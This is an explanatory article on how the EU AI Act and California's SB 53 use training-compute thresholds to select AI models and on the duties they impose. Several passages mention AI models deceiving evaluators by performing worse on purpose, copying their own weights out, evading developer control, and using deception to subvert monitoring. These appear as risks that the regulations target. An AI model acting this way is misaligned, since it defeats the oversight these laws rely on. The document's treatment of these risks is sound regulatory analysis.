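# Model obligations triggered by training compute in the EU AI Act and California law

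## What is training compute, and why do laws use it to single out models?

The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) place duties on companies that make certain large AI models. Both laws pick out those models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and California's is ten times higher, at 10^26. Once a model is trained, its developer may run thousands or millions of copies of it, which neither threshold counts.

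### Weights, training and copies

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. These numbers and the model's architecture, the pattern in which the computer combines them, determine the output for a given input. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as an iterative process that exposes the model to a large amount of data and adapts the parameters as it goes. In each round of training a language model, roughly, the computer feeds in a stretch of text, uses the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), scores the predictions against the real text, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. A large training run works through trillions of tokens.

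Training produces a file of weights. Running the model to produce output is called inference, and it ordinarily does not change the weights. An operator loads the file onto suitable chips and enters a prompt. Each running instance is a copy of the model, and operators can run as many copies as they have chips for. The copies start identical and diverge only because they process different text.

Training a model takes far more hardware than running it, which is called inference. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, developers commonly train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation, while one instance needs only a few dozen for inference. Copying a trained model takes even less hardware. Meta's Llama 3 405B, for example, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its weights.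 Its 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, make a file of about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that training the model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, none of which have to be repeated to copy the file.

Epoch AI concludes from this that, price effects aside, a company with twice the compute could double its output just by running twice as many copies, and that money spent on a better model improves every copy at once. If the weights give a model some dangerous ability, every copy has it too, which is one reason a regulator might want to examine the model before the copies exist.

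### How to count the operations

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion such operations per second. At that rate, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed. Half as many chips could do it in two weeks, and the total counted under the law would be the same.

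*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a now-standard rule of thumb for estimating the number of operations without counting them one by one. It applies most directly to a dense model, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. For each weight, the computer multiplies an incoming number by the weight and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process one token during inference.

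Training adds a second step, the backward pass, in which the computer works out how a small change in each weight would have changed the error. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing computer code, explains why this step costs about twice as much as the first: the computer has to calculate the effect of changes in the weights and also of changes in the inputs to each layer. The backward pass therefore adds about 4N operations to the original 2N. For a model trained on D tokens:

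Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Inference compute ≈ 2 × N per token

The rule leaves out some of the computation used to compare each token with the tokens before it, and this computation grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that term because it was a small fraction of the total in the models they studied. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, and *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation* (2026) count only those active weights as N. The second paper still describes the 2N and 6N estimates as standard practice.

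*UberWeb* lists Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of the AI Act's threshold. A model of that size would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to cross the threshold. Llama 3 405B's training compute was nearly four times the AI Act's threshold but well under half of California's.

Training uses 6N operations per token and inference uses 2N, so all the copies of a model together will have used as much compute as its training once they have processed three times as many tokens as the training run did. For Llama 3 405B, that is around 47 trillion tokens. This ordinary use does not count towards either threshold.

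A threshold on training compute also treats two models alike when one needs much less compute to run. A developer can reach 10^25 FLOP with 100 billion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens, or with 50 billion parameters and about 33 trillion tokens. The smaller model needs half as many operations per token, so the same data centre could run roughly twice as many copies of it.

### The case for compute as a legal trigger

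Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest early case for using training compute in law. They addressed a practical problem. A regulator wants to know which general-purpose models deserve attention, preferably before they are released, but cannot list everything such models might do, so it needs something it can measure.

The first and most contested reason for choosing compute is that it correlates with capability. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as training compute rises. Their fitted exponent of 0.050 means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, provided the developer picks a suitable model size and has enough data. Their models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by present standards, but Erben and colleagues reproduce a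 later comparison of 231 language models in which larger runs also reached lower loss. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on tasks. Heim and Koessler argue that a more capable model can do more damage if people misuse it or if it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

They also link compute to the number of copies in use, because people can be expected to use a more capable model more widely. People can also be expected to rely on it more heavily, so more is at stake when it fails. On this reasoning, compute is a proxy for both what a model can do and how widely it will be used, though the second is a forecast. A compute threshold may therefore cover a highly capable model that its developer never releases and miss a slightly weaker one with a hundred million users.

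Compute's biggest advantage over other measures, such as test results and user numbers, is that it can be estimated earlier. A large training run takes months of planning and a great deal of money, so the developer knows the intended number of parameters and tokens beforehand and can estimate the compute from them. An early estimate also lets the developer put security in place before there are any weights to steal, which matters because later security can't protect a copy that has already been stolen.

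Outsiders can also check training compute, in principle. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how many were used and for how long without looking at the training data or the model's design. Heim and Koessler also think compute is hard to game. A developer can adjust a model to score lower on a particular test while keeping most of its abilities, but for a given design and training method, cutting compute makes the model worse. Better methods let later developers get the same capability from less compute. Heim and Koessler class this as ordinary progress, not evasion. That seems right as a description, but a model that falls below the threshold because of better methods is just as capable as one deliberately kept below it.

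Last, training compute tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. These figures assume a chip rental price that they call optimistic and exclude staff and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore applies to well-funded developers and spares most universities and start-ups. It spares fewer of them over time, because the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. Epoch AI has pointed out that a threshold will eventually cover a large number of models unless it is raised.

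Heim and Koessler proposed using training compute as a first filter, not as a measure of risk. They call it a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Under their proposal, a developer whose model crosses the threshold would have to notify the regulator and examine the model closely, and the findings would then determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights, could apply from the start, provided the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. They argue that rules on copyright or on discrimination in hiring should not depend on compute at all.

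Heim and Koessler compare the compute threshold with other screening rules, among them the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives extra duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. They reject user numbers as a first filter for models because nobody has them before release, but they suggest that regulators might combine user numbers with training compute to catch the most widely used models.

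Heim and Koessler claim that compute is better than the other measures available as early. To refute that, a critic would have to offer a better early measure as well as show that compute predicts risk poorly. Officials have mostly accepted the claim on those terms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as an "imperfect proxy" but, for now, the most suitable basis for deciding which models are general-purpose. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary tools" and wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number. Erben and colleagues reach much the same view as Heim and Koessler, but Heim co-wrote their study, so it is hardly independent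 support.

### From Executive Order 14110 to the present thresholds

The 10^26 threshold entered US federal policy with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the reporting rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

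Companies had to report who owned and possessed the weights, how they protected them, and what their safety tests had found, including tests of whether a model could replicate itself. The earliest of these compute triggers therefore already covered, in part, where copies might go. The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters, a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

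President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), his Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 instead uses classified tests of a model's ability in cyber operations to decide which models it covers, and it asks developers to submit to review voluntarily.

By then the EU had written compute into its AI Act, published in July 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to its systemic-risk tier, which carries the heaviest duties. Erben and colleagues think legislators probably chose this threshold to cover the most advanced models of the time, and they recommend raising it to 10^26. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement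 began in August 2026. The Commission's guidelines use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the compute threshold and drops the cost test. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase as in Biden's order, which is no longer in force.

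The thresholds in force in December 2026 appear below, including one for downstream modifiers, which are companies that change a model someone else made. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the modifier threshold is an indicative test from the Commission's guidelines, which give fixed substitute figures for modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute.

| Source of the rule | Threshold | Effect of crossing it |
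|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines (EU) | More than 10^23 FLOP, for a model that can generate language, or images or video from text | Indicates that the model is a general-purpose AI model |
| AI Act, Article 51(2) (EU) | More than 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes high-impact capabilities, which place the model in the systemic-risk tier |
| Commission guidelines (EU) | A modification using more than one third of the original model's training compute | Indicates that the downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model |
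| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Makes a foundation model a frontier model; its developer is a large frontier developer if revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year |

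## How does a model enter the EU's systemic-risk tier, and what must its provider do?

The AI Act sorts general-purpose AI models into two tiers. Article 53 imposes documentation and copyright duties on the providers of all these models. Article 55 adds safety and security duties for providers of models in the systemic-risk tier, which a model normally enters because its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether free or paid. The provider can be based anywhere in the world.

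The EU amended the Act in July 2026, among other things to postpone its rules on high-risk AI systems. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes no changes between Article 50(7) and Article 56(6), so Articles 51 to 55, which set out the two tiers and their duties, read as they did in 2024.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because this definition is hard to apply and a great many companies have to apply it, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a numerical test of 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The test applies to models that generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

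The 10^23 FLOP figure comes from Recital 98, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose. It suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission first proposed a lower figure but raised it because the examples below 10^23 were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

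The test can err in both directions, and when it does, the model's actual abilities determine whether it is general-purpose. The guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech. It passes the test but is not general-purpose, because it does only one thing well. A chess program trained with the same compute fails the test because it generates neither language nor pictures. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it can handle a wide range of tasks.

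Article 53 then requires four things of the provider:

- It must keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.
- It must give companies that build products on the model the information they need to do so.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect the reservations of rights holders who do not want their work used.
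- It must publish a summary of the content used for training, following the AI Office's template.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before placing the model on the market. Providers of free and open-source models with public weights are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier.

A provider can comply with Article 53 without finding out whether its model is dangerous. The article requires it to record the results of whatever tests it ran, but not to look for particular hazards or address them.

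### Two routes into the systemic-risk tier

Under Article 51, a model belongs to the systemic-risk tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission confirms in its guidelines that this standard does not refer to any fixed level of ability.

The Act allows the Commission to set benchmarks for recognising such capabilities, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, still gives only one number for this, the 10^25 FLOP presumption in Article 51(2). The presumption applies without a Commission decision. A model enters the tier, and its provider's duties begin, as soon as the model meets the condition.

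The Commission can also designate a model trained below the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of users. The provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

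The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to report it as required. The provider's duties still apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission may fine the provider for not reporting the model.

The Act's definition of systemic risk is broader than the compute presumption. It covers risks specific to high-impact capabilities that have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the definition, such harm can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning among the many companies and products that depend on one model. So the legislators considered how widely a model spreads, although the compute presumption does not depend on it.

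### Notification, often before training starts

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's current online edition of the Act, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities "or it becomes known that it will be met". The two weeks usually start when the provider knows the model will meet the condition because, according to Recital 112, companies can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

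The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before they begin the large pre-training run, which builds a model's general abilities. Suppose a company plans to train a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company has two weeks to notify the Commission, even if training will take another three months.

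A company planning half as many parameters would estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP and have nothing to report yet. It must still track its actual and expected compute during training and afterwards, because later training of the same model also counts. For example, another 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would put the model over the threshold.

The notification must give the estimate of training compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it. This is enough to show that the model meets the condition, which is all Article 52 requires. At this stage, the provider does not have to tell the Commission how many copies it plans to run or who will use them.

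Through notification, the Commission learns early that a model is coming and can ask questions. The Act does not require a provider to wait for permission before training or releasing a model.

### Contesting the presumption

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can argue that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The provider must make this argument with its notification and carries the burden of proof.

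The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. A company might have used a lot of compute on a poor design or on a model with a narrow purpose. The European Commission expects providers to support this argument with benchmark results or, if training has not finished, with forecasts of those results based on how performance has grown with scale. It strongly advises them to add any other information relevant to capability, such as the architecture, the number of parameters, how they selected training data and the tools the model will use. It then assesses whether the evidence is "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. This will be harder to show the further the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

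The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its argument, and they remain in force if the Commission rejects it. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, but they can return if the facts change substantially or if the provider's information was misleading. Before the Commission rejects an argument, the provider receives a draft of the decision and can respond to it.

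A provider might instead concede that its model is as capable as the most advanced models but argue that its safeguards make it harmless. The European Commission does not accept this argument, whether the safeguards are already in place or only planned. On its reading, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating under Article 55. The provider can use the safeguards to meet its duties under that article.

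It would be odd if safeguards could keep a model out of the systemic-risk tier, since a provider could then escape the duty to test them by promising that they work. Safeguards also tend to be less durable than capabilities. A filter that blocks dangerous answers is separate from the model's weights, so anyone who steals the weights can run the model without it. Further training can also undo the training that made a model refuse dangerous requests.

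The distinction between safety measures and capabilities is not perfectly sharp. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is arguably a safety measure, but it also changes what the model can do, and the guidelines list data selection among the facts relevant to capability. A company could presumably rely on this, provided the finished model no longer matched the most advanced ones. The phrase "specific characteristics" in Article 52 might also allow a court to give more weight to safeguards than the Commission does, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

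The Act also has no express procedure for removing a model from the systemic-risk tier if it entered through the compute threshold and has since become ordinary. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, so a model that qualified in 2025 may have fallen far behind by 2027. But a provider can contest the presumption only when it notifies the Commission, and Article 52(5) offers reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated.

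### The four duties under Article 55

Article 55 states the additional duties in four short paragraphs and leaves out most of the detail. Much of it is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, which is voluntary, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, deal with Article 53.

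**Evaluation.** The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. These include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things, as an attacker would. They might disguise a request for help with a weapon as a chemistry exercise, or give the model tools and see whether it can break into a computer network.

The Code requires signatories to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. They must also try to reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for instance by performing worse on purpose. They need independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early enough and found nobody qualified.

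**Assessment and mitigation.** The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, placing on the market or use. This is the broadest of the four duties because it covers the model's effects in the world as well as its test results, and continues for as long as the model exists. The European Commission considers that period to begin with the large pre-training run. Assessment can combine continuous monitoring with more thorough reviews at intervals and before important decisions.

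Signatories to the Code must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for others. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the same four and adds threats to fundamental rights.

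Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework that explains how it will assess these risks and how much risk it will accept. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. For each model it then writes a Model Report, which records the evaluations and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The signatory normally sends the AI Office this report by the time the model goes on the market, and sends updates at least every six months for its most capable models. If the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria, the signatory must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

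The Code requires each company to set a risk limit and justify it, but the weak point is that the company chooses the limit by its own criteria. Two signatories could set quite different limits for the same danger and both follow the Code's procedure. The AI Office can object to a limit it finds too generous, and how much the duty constrains a company will depend largely on whether the Office does so.

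**Serious incidents.** The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The Code turns this into deadlines for an initial report, counted from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
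| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Of the provider's duties, this one depends most directly on what running copies of the model do. Even after a thorough evaluation before release, a provider may learn only from incidents how the model behaves in a hospital or a power company. But it can report only what it finds out, and it finds out much less about copies that run on other companies' computers.

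**Cybersecurity.** The provider must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. For a trained model, this mainly means preventing theft of the weights. The Code requires signatories to state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, including outside criminals and insiders. Signatories must also encrypt unreleased weights, keep a register of every device and location where they store them, and prevent people from copying them to devices the signatory does not manage. The register is about as close as the Code comes to counting copies of a model, but it covers stored copies, each of which may supply many running ones.

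The Code drops its security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but this exemption means that one company's decision to publish its weights can lower the protection that the Code requires of others.

### Who signed the Code, and what a signature is worth

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

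A provider that refuses to sign the Code of Practice must still comply with Article 55. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Providers that follow neither must show the Commission that they comply by "alternative adequate means". In practice, the Code is still the benchmark. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed or to be complying with the Code's three chapters in some other way.

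Signing a code of practice gives a provider less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. Following a standard creates a presumption that the provider complies with the duties the standard covers. The European Parliament and Council state in the recitals to the 2026 amendments that codes of practice create no such presumption. The amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result. Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code, a word left over from the earlier procedure, but according to the recitals, providers can rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

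The main benefit of signing a code is a simpler relationship with the regulator, who knows what to check. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a provider's commitments under a code when setting a fine.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

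The Commission can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, it may require access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including access beyond what the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Otherwise, the provider could watch the tests and might tune the model to pass them.

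An evaluator with access to the weights can test what a stolen copy of the model could do without its filters. An outsider using the ordinary interface sees the model only with all its filters in place.

If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, or have the provider withdraw or recall the model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that the Commission could go as far as a recall in extreme cases. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings, including by keeping a model off the market, if it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage.

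Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the limit when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would face at most €600 million. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a higher ceiling of €35 million or 7 per cent for practices that the Act bans outright. Before fining a model provider, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the end of the conduct to act, but each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

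The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems, the finished products built on models, than it has over the models themselves. The Office now supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. It can enter a provider's premises in the EU, examine its records and question its staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a provider that does not cooperate. These powers are for enforcing the rules on systems, and the Act's articles on models contain no equivalent right to enter premises.

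### Staffing and the first months of enforcement

Evaluating a frontier model takes specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. Under the amended Act, the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", subject to the ordinary budget procedure. According to a recital, the office should have enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise. Neither passage sets a number, so the commitment is hard to enforce. Politis reported that the Commission was expanding its staff as enforcement began.

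The Office can draw on outside help. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, is its Lead Scientific Adviser and supports its work on testing models. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel first met only shortly before enforcement started. The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, or choose other experts through an open call. When the Commission judges experts' independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible but awkward, because the people with the most practice in testing frontier models have often gained it by working for the companies that make them.

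The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026. Mätzler writes that on 24 August the AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models a document headed "Simple request for information", with additional questions about Article 55 duties for providers in the systemic-risk tier. Mätzler's firm represents such providers, which gives him a close view of the matter but also an interest in it. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

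Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She said they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies. The Office has also opened separate complaint channels for companies that build on someone else's model and for whistleblowers inside AI companies. Both groups may know about a missed notification or a neglected test long before the Office could find out.

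Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act, and the 2026 amendments did not change that deadline. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is one such model.

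## What does California require of frontier developers?

California requires less of AI developers than the EU does. Under SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about certain serious incidents. If its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

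### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, combined the 10^26-operation threshold with a cost test of $100 million. At the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, the same sum would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 after two years and 5.7 × 10^26 after four. The cost test would have raised the bill's effective threshold over time without a vote. SB 53 has no cost test, so its threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature changes it.

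SB 1047 would have required much more than disclosure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to turn off models under their direct control. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or an imminent threat to the public. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) also lists safety testing and annual third-party audits among the requirements. The bill would also have imposed duties on companies that supply computing power for training and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee development.

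Newsom warned, in a message quoted by The Hill, that the bill's focus on the "most expensive and large-scale models" might falsely reassure people, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He had a point, since a modest model trained on virus genomes could be more dangerous than a large chatbot. That is presumably why Biden's executive order set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data. But Newsom's objection is a reason to cover more models, and the law he signed a year later has the same compute threshold and no rule for small, specialised ones.

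The requirements for companies above the threshold changed more between SB 1047 and SB 53, though how much is open to argument. The AI blogger thezvi commented on the veto that SB 1047 mostly just required a developer to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That description also roughly fits SB 53.

### The expert report of June 2025

Newsom's veto message called for regulation based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the message led to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose final report Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025. The report's guiding principle was "trust but verify", meaning that the state should let companies design their own safety practices, because they hold most of the expertise on their own models, but make them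 disclose enough for others to check.

Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, before the legislature. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of 9 July 2025, announced that he was expanding it in line with the report. The final law requires public disclosure and incident reports and protects whistleblowers, whom the working group had emphasised. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

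SB 53 follows the "trust" part of "trust but verify" more fully than the "verify" part. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all did so consistently. SB 53 makes publication compulsory. It gives no state agency the right to test a model or examine its weights, and a large developer only has to describe its approach to using outside assessors.

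### Which models and companies the law covers

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given by the law firm Goodwin (2025). AGORA, an archive of AI laws, includes the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The statute defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model once its training, including the developer's later training of the same model, exceeds 10^26 operations. A program that only predicts the weather would fall outside the law however much compute it used.

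A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun training one and intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run. Unlike the AI Act, SB 53 does not require the company to notify anyone at that point, so the state may first learn of the model when the developer releases it.

A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A developer owned by a big technology group therefore qualifies even if it has no revenue of its own. A minority investor's revenue does not count unless the investor controls the developer.

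Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
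- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Falls in share prices do not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful federal government activity.

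The statute does not define "single incident", which matters for a model that runs as many copies. If a million copies each defrauded someone of $2,000, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the statutory figure, but a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or a million. If the losses had a common cause in the shared weights, that would be a good argument for treating them as one incident, though the spread of victims and dates would be an argument against.

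### Duties of every frontier developer

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A smaller developer's report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. It does not have to include anything about safety tests. These requirements are the same however many copies of the model the developer runs.

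The statute defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A model that stays inside the company does not need a transparency report.

Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

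- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

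Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone is harmed. Developers have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. The EU's Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to report such a theft, whether or not it causes harm. The difference matters because stolen weights can be run as any number of copies, and it is best for officials to learn of the theft before that happens.

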